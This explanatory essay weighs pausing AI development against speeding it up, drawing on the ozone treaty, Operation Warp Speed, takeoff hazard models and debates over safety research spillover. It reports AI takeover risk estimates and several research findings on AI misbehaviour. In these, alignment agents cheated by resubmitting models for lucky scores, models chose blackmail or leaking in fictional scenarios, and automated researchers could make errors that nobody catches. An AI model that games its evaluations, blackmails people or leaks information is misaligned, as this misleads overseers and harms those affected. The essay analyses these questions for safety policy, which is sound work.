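Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans by 1978, which was cheap because pump sprays already existed. In 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required high-income countries to cut CFCs by half by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban, and within a decade of the protocol CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 percent.

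Research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals grew sharply after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, which weakens the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because companies already had substitutes. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with those for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents and articles on the substitutes, and the number was not growing. Afterwards patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to the earlier period. A second method, which builds an artificial comparison group out of other chemicals, gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 percent.

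Dugoua found that patents climbed gradually after the signing, and the increase became statistically clear only two or three years later. If companies had already had substitutes and were waiting to patent them, there should have been a burst of patents straight away. Chemists had known most of the molecules on paper for decades, but they did not know enough about how poisonous they were or how to make them work in existing equipment. The treaty gave companies a reason to find out. What they learned made the next round of cuts cheaper, so governments could agree to more.

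The Montreal Protocol is the best historical evidence that slowing a hazard can speed up the protection against it. Restricting CFCs did not take money away from the people working on substitutes, because the companies that sold CFCs were well placed to develop and sell the substitutes. The treaty also discouraged countries from staying out by restricting CFC trade with non-members and threatening to ban trade with them in products made with CFCs. Violations eventually show up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

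### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to deliver COVID-19 vaccines faster. Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. The government took on much of that financial risk by paying companies to build production lines and make doses while trials were still running, and by promising to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. US regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which was unusually quick for its time, took about four years.

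Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for those eleven months. Moderna had injected its first volunteer in March, before the program existed, and researchers could build on years of work on related coronaviruses. Pfizer took no federal money for development, although it had an advance order for 100 million doses. British regulators authorized its vaccine nine days before American regulators did. The program probably made its clearest difference in manufacturing, but it still missed its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month the government had delivered about 50 million doses, and clinics had given about 31 million.

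By hurrying a defense, the government avoided the problems of the other four cases. Competition helped, since another country's vaccine protected people too, and nobody had to check whether rivals were complying with restrictions. But the vaccine came after the hazard, and more than 300,000 Americans had already died of COVID-19 by mid-December. Grace cites the vaccine trials as an example of the harm caution can do, because many people died while they ran.

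### What AI has in common with these cases

AI has a bottleneck much like those in the nuclear and ozone cases. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on ASML's machines. Whoever controls that supply can refuse to sell, as suppliers of nuclear equipment do, or punish those who stay outside an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did. Few companies train frontier models, so the group that would have to agree is perhaps closer in size to the scientists at Asilomar than to the software industry.

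The financial incentives in AI are very different from those in the earlier cases. CFCs were one product line among many for their manufacturers, and most gain-of-function researchers had no product to sell. Recombinant DNA is the case closest to AI because the technique turned out to be extremely valuable, and restraint began to weaken within three years. An AI company cannot easily sell a substitute for capability the way a chemical company could sell a new refrigerant. Some companies might profit from safer models if customers or regulators insisted on them, which would make AI more like the ozone case.

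AI also moves faster than these earlier technologies. The Montreal Protocol gave industry eleven years to cut CFCs by half, and even the research it prompted took two or three years to appear in patent records. In the invented timeline, the whole gap is only 24 months. Enrichment plants take years to build, which gives other countries time to notice and respond, whereas a company can improve an existing AI model in months.

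Violations of an agreement to slow AI would also be harder to detect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, but a training run looks much like any other use of a large data center. People can also copy a finished model at almost no cost, which they can't do with a uranium plant.

The vaccine effort had the advantage of a definite target, which only some AI defenses share. Scientists knew the virus's sequence within weeks, and a trial could show whether a vaccine worked. Governments could pay people to find and repair security holes in much the same way, funding many attempts at once and buying the ones that succeed. Alignment has no agreed test comparable to a vaccine trial, so a government could fund a lot of alignment work without knowing which results to buy.

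## When does delay lower the risk, and when does it add to it?

Biologists used the months before Asilomar to work out containment rules, so their pause left them better prepared. A pause in AI development might do the same, or it might only keep people exposed to danger for longer. Which happens depends on how the danger builds up and on what people learn while they wait.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard grows with the time people spend in a vulnerable position. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives nuclear war and large asteroid strikes as examples, since the chance that one has happened grows every year. Step hazard comes with a particular risky event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and delaying the event doesn't increase the hazard. In AI development, state hazard is the danger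 of each month that a model of a given capability is running. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose behavior nobody knows yet.

Suppose a company needs ten advances to reach some level of capability. Each advance adds 0.02 to the total hazard, and each month of running its models adds 0.005. (These numbers are invented, and the formula from the earlier timeline turns a total hazard H into a probability of 1 − e^(−H).) At one advance a month, the advances add 0.2 and ten months of running add 0.05, so the chance of catastrophe is 22 percent. At half speed, the advances still add 0.2 but twenty months of running add 0.1, so the slowdown raises the chance to 26 percent. If researchers used the extra ten months to make every advance half as dangerous, the chance would be 18 percent.

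### Gan's hazard equation

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines the two kinds of danger with the effect of safety research:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of F] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model. It runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of running a model of that capability. The term k(F) is the danger of each unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed at which F rises gives the monthly step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning models, seeing what happens inside them and testing them. Both hazards are multiplied by e^(−S), so every 0.69 added to S halves them.

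Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the equation doesn't cover people misusing AI that works as intended. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models protects equally well against stronger ones.

A company that moves twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so its total step hazard doesn't depend on speed. A slower company faces more total state hazard because it spends longer at every level. If safety research produces no knowledge, S stays at zero, and spreading the same advances over more months only adds exposure. Gan tests a rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research and leaves 7.7 percent for capability research, against 50 percent at full speed. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability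 of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company do its research with models 21 months out of date would raise it by 16.8 points, because that slows the company most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. Gan also proves that limiting capability research to a constant lower share adds to the danger if safety research is only very slightly effective.

### How much a company would have to learn

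Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters judged that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These are opinions, and other forecasters are much less worried. Gan cites one group that gave a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher said 5 to 10 percent.

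Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so Gan infers it from another of the forecasters' judgments. They thought that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 40. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would have the same effect. If so, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent.

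Suppose a government promises to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month, about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and to let no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within one month. That is about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of allowed delay.

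Safety research could therefore be less productive than Gan assumed, but if it is less than 0.57 times as productive, the halvings would take more than 30 months and no policy could keep both promises. The actual minimum is higher than 0.57, because a company that put all its compute into safety for 30 months would never build the stronger model.

Gan's practical plan is called learn-then-replay. For a year, the company puts all its compute into safety research and makes no capability progress. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so after a year the company can repeat its original research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety. The company keeps both promises under this plan as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan doesn't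 know whether a cleverer policy would work if that figure is between 0.57 and 0.69.

If research productivity is exactly 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent is for research as productive as Gan assumed, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit. With research that productive, learn-then-replay would leave a 2 percent risk. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and the loss would come early because they would get no service for 30 months. It is hard to imagine a company volunteering for that. If the government could be sure that research is as productive as assumed, the company could instead learn for seven and a half months and then keep serving customers with 39 percent of its compute. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk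 would be 8 percent.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months at full speed, learn-then-replay would reduce five-year services by 43 percent. If half of what researchers learned at the start no longer worked on the final models, the plan would fail even with research as productive as Gan assumed. If the starting risk were 10 percent instead of 75 and the government lowered its monthly limit in proportion, safety research would still have to be exactly as productive.

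A limit on monthly danger can also raise the overall risk. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, a company that slows down whenever it reaches Gan's limit falls 25 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe ends up 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed. The risk accumulates because the company spends a long time running models right at the limit. Thirty months at a monthly danger of 0.0492 would by themselves carry a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

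### What has to improve during the wait

Gan's company becomes safer because it spends compute on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider technology as a whole and usually favor speed. In their simplest model, the danger each year depends only on how advanced technology is, so all of it is state hazard. Humanity has to pass through every level once, and moving faster means spending less time at each. If the danger never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and speed makes no difference to whether it happens. Stopping for good wouldn't prevent it either, because people would then face the danger of their current level forever.

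They also expect people to become more willing to pay for safety as incomes rise. Danger could then rise with economic growth at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have, and with faster growth the safer period would come sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument. Suppose the hazard rises with technology, while laws and other safeguards reduce it on a schedule that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. After t years the safeguards have divided the hazard by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard over all future time adds up to 2, which leaves humanity a 14 percent chance of never having a catastrophe. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard adds up to infinity and the chance is zero. Slower growth helps here for the same reason it did in the earlier table of defenses, because the safeguards take a fixed number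 of years.

The effect of speed on step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, is less clear. If each dangerous experiment has the same chance of ending in disaster no matter when somebody runs it, running them all sooner doesn't change the total risk from them. Their argument for speed is about accelerating everything equally, and they accept that putting defenses first may do more against pandemics.

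When the danger comes from a single large step, the question is how long to delay it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers a superintelligent system that could go catastrophically wrong when people deploy it, but would protect them from other threats if it went right. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success exceeds the yearly chance of extinction from everything else. In one of Binder's examples, the deployment risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, and the other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year. Delay stops helping once the deployment risk has fallen to about 1 percent, because another year would then lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points, roughly the risk the other dangers would add in that year.

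Binder points out that a government fearing for its own survival has more to gain from deploying early than humanity does. If it put its yearly chance of being destroyed at 1 percent, by the same calculation it would deploy once the risk of doing so fell to about 9 percent. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 could therefore lead that government to deploy, when everyone else would be better off if it waited until the risk was 1 percent.

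Waiting also helps only if people can learn without scaling the technology up further. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, distinguishes learning by doing, which happens as a company scales a technology up, from learning by waiting, which happens because some effects take time to show. It assumes that scaling up can't be reversed, so learning by doing can commit people to something harmful. Learning by waiting postpones the benefits. The company in the model may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

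Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how much the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap keeps the option of holding back if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. The regulator would have no reason to abandon the cap later, which they show is not true of any other policy with the same guarantee. A cap can stop growth completely for a while, but slow growth lets people learn in both ways.

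### When is a pause worth most?

In Gan's model, an extra month of pause removes some danger and adds some. The amount removed is the share of later danger that a month of research eliminates, multiplied by all the danger still to come. The amount added is the danger of running the current AI model for another month. At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research, the extra month removes 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and adds only 0.002, because the early AI model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months.

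By month 15.9, a pause at the usual rate of safety research adds more risk than it removes. Pausing helps until month 16.7 if the company moves its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, but only until month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers.

It could still be better to wait before pausing, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and early lessons may not apply to later models. Gan compared 12-month pauses that differ only in when they begin, with the freed compute going to safety. Every row starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

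| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, pausing at once | Fall in risk, pausing in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as at the start | all | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| three times as high | all | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| same as at the start | half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
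| three times as high | half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both reasons apply, and even then it gains just three points. Pausing too early is a small mistake in this table, but pausing in the last few weeks would be a large one. A strict limit on monthly danger can still push the pause later. Under the last row's assumptions, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within a limit of 0.15 a month. Earlier pauses fail because what researchers learn fades too much before the final models arrive, and later ones begin after the company has already broken the limit.

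In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) recommends pausing just after developers have an AI that could become a superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Until then, he argues, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects very fast safety progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

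How long to wait depends on the speed of safety progress. People don't need to wait long if progress is very fast, and they gain little by waiting if it is very slow. The longest delays make sense when progress is slow but still useful. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing.

In Bostrom's model, developers can also test the system as they go and use the results to decide when to launch it. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time, so the tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. This is better than a pause of fixed length, but only if whoever is in charge is willing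 to act on a failed test.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about timing largely because they make different assumptions about the risk from a finished system before its release. In Bostrom's main model, the system adds no danger while it waits, although he also considers a world that grows more dangerous around that time. Gan's state hazard applies to any running model and is very high near the end of takeoff. Researchers have to run a model to study it, so the best time to pause depends largely on whether they can contain it while they do. If they can, a late pause adds little risk and probably teaches them more than an early one. If they can't, they need to have stopped earlier. Gan's table suggests that stopping early is safer for someone who doesn't know whether containment will work, as long as early safety knowledge mostly carries over to later models.

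### The overhang objection

A pause may not help if AI catches up quickly afterwards. Chip makers keep producing chips during the pause and researchers keep having ideas, so when it ends, companies can use all the accumulated chips and ideas at once. Bostrom warns that this overhang could lead to explosive progress, riskier than steady progress, in a world that has had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In his most extreme scenario, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and then nobody can control them. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has a similar worry about compute left unused under an international agreement.

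A pause can lower the risk even if progress is faster afterwards. In Gan's equation, total step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly, and a company that catches up spends less time running each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which nobody learns anything about safety, adds 0.028 to the total hazard because the early model is still running. But compute has quadrupled by the time the company resumes, so it passes through the later levels faster and avoids 0.201 of hazard. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because the company is running a much more dangerous model while it waits.

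Much of this depends on the assumption that monthly step hazard is proportional to speed. If it grew with the square of speed, making the same advances twice as fast would quadruple the monthly hazard for half as long, doubling the total. The hazard could easily grow that way, because when a company moves from one model to the next within weeks, testers have less time to notice problems, and a mistake in one model can carry over to its successor before anyone corrects it. Gan acknowledges that the favorable result would then no longer be guaranteed.

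A better reply is that companies don't have to use all the compute they have accumulated to go faster. Under learn-then-replay, that overhang makes the plan feasible, because a company can repeat its old pace with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap on growth per period would also prevent a sudden jump, if the regulator kept it in place when the pause ended. So the objection applies mainly to pauses with no rule for what comes next. Such a rule would still be hard to enforce, because companies would be most tempted to race ahead at the end of a pause.

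The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but companies that cannot train stronger models may buy fewer chips. A pause that also limited data center construction would leave less unused compute. It would also give safety researchers less compute, and it would not stop ideas from accumulating.

Bostrom also warns that if people pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may be unwilling to pause again when it would help more. That is a reason to be careful about the early start that does so well in Gan's calculations. A pause meant to be brief could also become permanent without anybody deciding that it should.

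### Dangers that continue while AI waits

Delaying AI leaves people exposed for longer to other things that could kill them, some of which a safe superintelligence might prevent. McAleese compares this added risk with the AI risk that a one-year delay would remove. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad. He also guesses that solving alignment would take about 50 years, so each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. If they were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove far more risk than it added.

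Dangers that people create are much larger. Clancy reports on a tournament in which 170 people, about half of them subject experts and half forecasters with good track records, estimated the risk of various disasters. The median expert gave a 1.2 percent chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2030, and 8 percent by 2050, which is a rise of about 0.3 percentage points a year. The forecasters gave 0.25 and 1.5 percent, a rise of about 0.06 points a year. Including pathogens that nobody engineered raises the annual risk to about 0.5 points for the experts and about 0.12 for the forecasters.

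Even if every one of these pandemics counted as an existential catastrophe, a year's delay would add less risk than the one point McAleese expects it to remove. Most of them would be far less severe, and advanced AI might not prevent them. But McAleese's figure is a guess. If a year of safety research lowered the AI risk by only 0.1 points, then by the experts' forecasts delay would add more risk than it removed, assuming that all the pandemics were existential catastrophes and that AI would prevent them.

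Bostrom favors less delay because he counts ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse aging. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left and that success would give them about 1,400. Launching immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone were above 97 percent. This is only an average, and few people would bet their lives at those odds. When Bostrom accounts for people's reluctance to risk the years they already expect to have, the best launch date moves later. The old and the sick would still want to launch sooner than the young and healthy.

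He also leaves out people who have not been born yet. Extinction would prevent them from ever existing, so someone who cares about them would accept a much longer delay to lower the chance of it. In his online note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to cover this view too but left it for later, and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In a discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

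The risk of dying while waiting for safer AI could also change. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without help from a superintelligence. Most people alive today could then expect to live another 50 years, and waiting that long would add no more to their risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

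## Does safety research also speed up dangerous AI?

A pause only helps if safety research makes progress during it. Gan's model treats that research as separate from the work that makes AI stronger, but in practice safety research can also make AI stronger.

Safety research can speed up AI capabilities in several ways. A model that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is easier to sell, and the company can spend the revenue on more chips. Some safety techniques have other uses, so a method for teaching a model to tell the truth may also work for teaching it to write better code. Tools for seeing what goes on inside a model can help engineers see why a training run is going badly. Safety work also draws people and money into AI, and some of both end up in capability research.

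Safety research can also draw talent away from capability research. An academic with students at the University of Melbourne made this point in the online discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, noting that many colleagues will publish papers on AI whether or not they study alignment.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that techniques that give people fine control over an AI system's behavior also give malicious people that control, even if the system becomes no more capable. The paper recommends that technical work on alignment routinely include a short assessment of this risk.

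### Training from human feedback

The standard example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model toward answers the second scores highly. Companies use RLHF to make chatbots helpful, but some of its developers wanted to make AI safe. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he worked on it at OpenAI.

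Paul Christiano expected simple RLHF to have problems, because people may not be able to judge the consequences of a powerful system's actions. He wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study and fix those problems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments.

Paul Christiano's first project at OpenAI, in 2017, went surprisingly well, but an early attempt with language models did not. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members began applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to OpenAI's products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January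 2023.

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. He argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He also thinks other developers would have found RLHF anyway, and that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, work nearly as well. In his view, avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then catching up suddenly.

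One critic, commenting on Christiano's post, guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano thought it succeeded because its free, easy chat interface let people see how good language models had already become. The critic later pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing, as evidence that a company without RLHF could not make a viable product, but this relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

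The two sides' estimates were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The other side estimated in reply that this could bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would matter three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, which would make the speedup 3 to 10 weeks if the effect grows in proportion.

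Another commenter argued that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. The reply was that doing something sooner matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This is right, but it also limits Christiano's defense, because if other developers were about to invent RLHF, his work brought both the harm and the safety benefits forward by only a short time. The dispute was mostly about the harm. The benefit, measured in months saved in learning to align AI, is much harder to estimate.

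### Publishing interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, piece by piece, how a neural network produces its answers. It could help researchers catch a model that conceals what it is doing, but it could also help engineers build more capable models. Supporters of publishing interpretability research argued that sharing results helps safety more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. They also saw little evidence that interpretability had improved capabilities.

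An opponent replied that interpretability has had little spillover only because it doesn't work well yet. This commenter thinks alignment needs roughly the level of understanding that would let researchers see how AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, chooses its moves and write the same algorithm by hand. That understanding would also help people build stronger systems. If so, the lack of spillover so far is weak evidence about the spillover from research that succeeds.

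At least one case shows that safety research can advance AI capabilities. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, interpretability work inspired the design of H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a type of neural network published in December 2022. H3 can handle longer inputs than the transformer, the design behind most language models. A single design is weak evidence, though, about how much this effect matters.

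Secrecy also has a drawback, because software tools improve when thousands of people use them and report problems. One participant would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner, over five years, if everyone then had good tools for looking inside their models. Others preferred to share results only among trusted researchers. Accepting the six-month speedup makes sense only if those tools bring a working defense forward by more than six months, which nobody can know in advance. It seems reasonable to publish most interpretability work and hold back a result when there is specific reason to think it will make models more capable.

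### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't. They gave 26 chat models twelve capability tests on subjects such as math, medicine and common sense. They combined the results into one score, which explained about 71 percent of the differences between models, and compared each model's rank on that score with its rank on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

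| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognizing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting tricks people use to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
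| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Biosecurity | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability and training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its better scores as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They also blame researchers who describe capability work as safety work to win grants. The choice of formula also matters, since two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had correlations of 95.5 and 20.1 percent with accuracy.

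These figures are often relevant to spillover, but they don't measure it. A high correlation shows that stronger models do better on a safety test, perhaps without anyone working on safety, but not that safety work makes models stronger. It also suggests that safety money spent on the problem being tested may be wasted, because larger models will probably fix it anyway. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models grow. By that standard, models' knowledge useful for weapons deserves more attention than their tendency to repeat common misconceptions.

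More recent work finds that the relationship between models' general ability and their safety depends heavily on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10, where 1 is perfect, between general ability and how safely models behave. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On one benchmark, in which models judge whether records of AI activity are unsafe, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another. Models with more academic knowledge were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. These correlations are imprecise because each comparison included about 20 models.

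*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to test the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A funder therefore can't rely on a single safety score to tell whether a project will improve safety without improving capability.

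### Automated safety research

Spillover would matter less if safety research became much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run alignment experiments on ten problems, including deception and flattery. For up to 48 hours, five AI agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's behavior and disqualified any method that clearly lowered scores in math, general knowledge or following instructions.

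The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favors the agents because they could try roughly 150 methods, while the people could not revise theirs. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 to 65 percent in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent after Anthropic's full training.

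This is good news for safety, but it doesn't show that spillover is small. The capability check rejected methods that weakened a model and would have passed any that strengthened it. The agents could presumably use the same procedure to raise scores on capability benchmarks, such as math tests. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get and some alignment failures may appear only during tasks that last days.

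The safety gains could also be smaller than they look. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, describes a worse possibility, that in research people find hard to judge, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company could then deploy a dangerous model believing it was safe. Counting such flawed work as progress on the defense would make the arrival gap look shorter than it is.

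### When spillover cancels the benefit

A safety project is worthwhile if it brings the defense forward by more months than it brings the hazard forward. In the invented timeline, the hazard arrives in month 12 and the defense in month 36. Suppose a project brings the defense forward by 8 months, to month 28. The table uses the same 1 percent monthly hazard rate and formula as before, 1 − e^(−0.01 × months).

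| Spillover brings the hazard forward by | Hazard arrives | Arrival gap | Chance of catastrophe in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | month 12 | 16 months | 15% |
| 2 months | month 10 | 18 months | 16% |
| 4 months | month 8 | 20 months | 18% |
| 8 months | month 4 | 24 months | 21% |
| 10 months | month 2 | 26 months | 23% |

The project breaks even if it speeds up dangerous AI by 8 months. By the same test, RLHF was worthwhile if it brought adequate alignment forward by more than it sped up dangerous AI, which was a few days by Christiano's estimate or ten weeks on the critic's assumptions.

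The test is too easy to pass when a project defends against one hazard but speeds up AI in general. Suppose stronger AI will bring five equally dangerous hazards, each arriving 24 months before its own defense. The project brings one defense forward by 8 months and all five hazards forward by 2. The gap for the hazard it defends against shrinks by 6 months, but the other four gaps grow by 2 months each, so total exposure rises by 2 months. To reduce total exposure, the project must bring its defense forward by more than five months for every month it brings the hazards forward. The requirement is less strict if stronger AI also speeds up the other four defenses.

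When safety research speeds up AI development, it can also set back other safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability, so they make less progress on safety before the next level arrives.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a version of this test for people who fund safety research. It derives a critical level of leakage into capabilities, above which the funding no longer achieves its purpose. This level is lower when safety is further behind, and higher when a project produces a lot of safety for each unit of leakage. The proposed fund would support only projects that fall below the critical level by some margin. But it would measure leakage with the correlations from Ren and colleagues, so it could reject useful work on truthfulness, because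 stronger models are more truthful anyway, and fund work on jailbreaks that happens to produce a better way of training models.

### Defenses outside AI

Vaccines and air filters avoid most of this problem. Testing a vaccine or installing filters in a school doesn't teach anyone how to train a better language model, and most of the people who do this work would not otherwise be building AI. The work adds little danger, so even a small gain in protection outweighs it. This conclusion is inferred from how the work is done, since there is little direct evidence on whether it speeds up AI. Gain-of-function research is an exception because it can make pathogens more dangerous.

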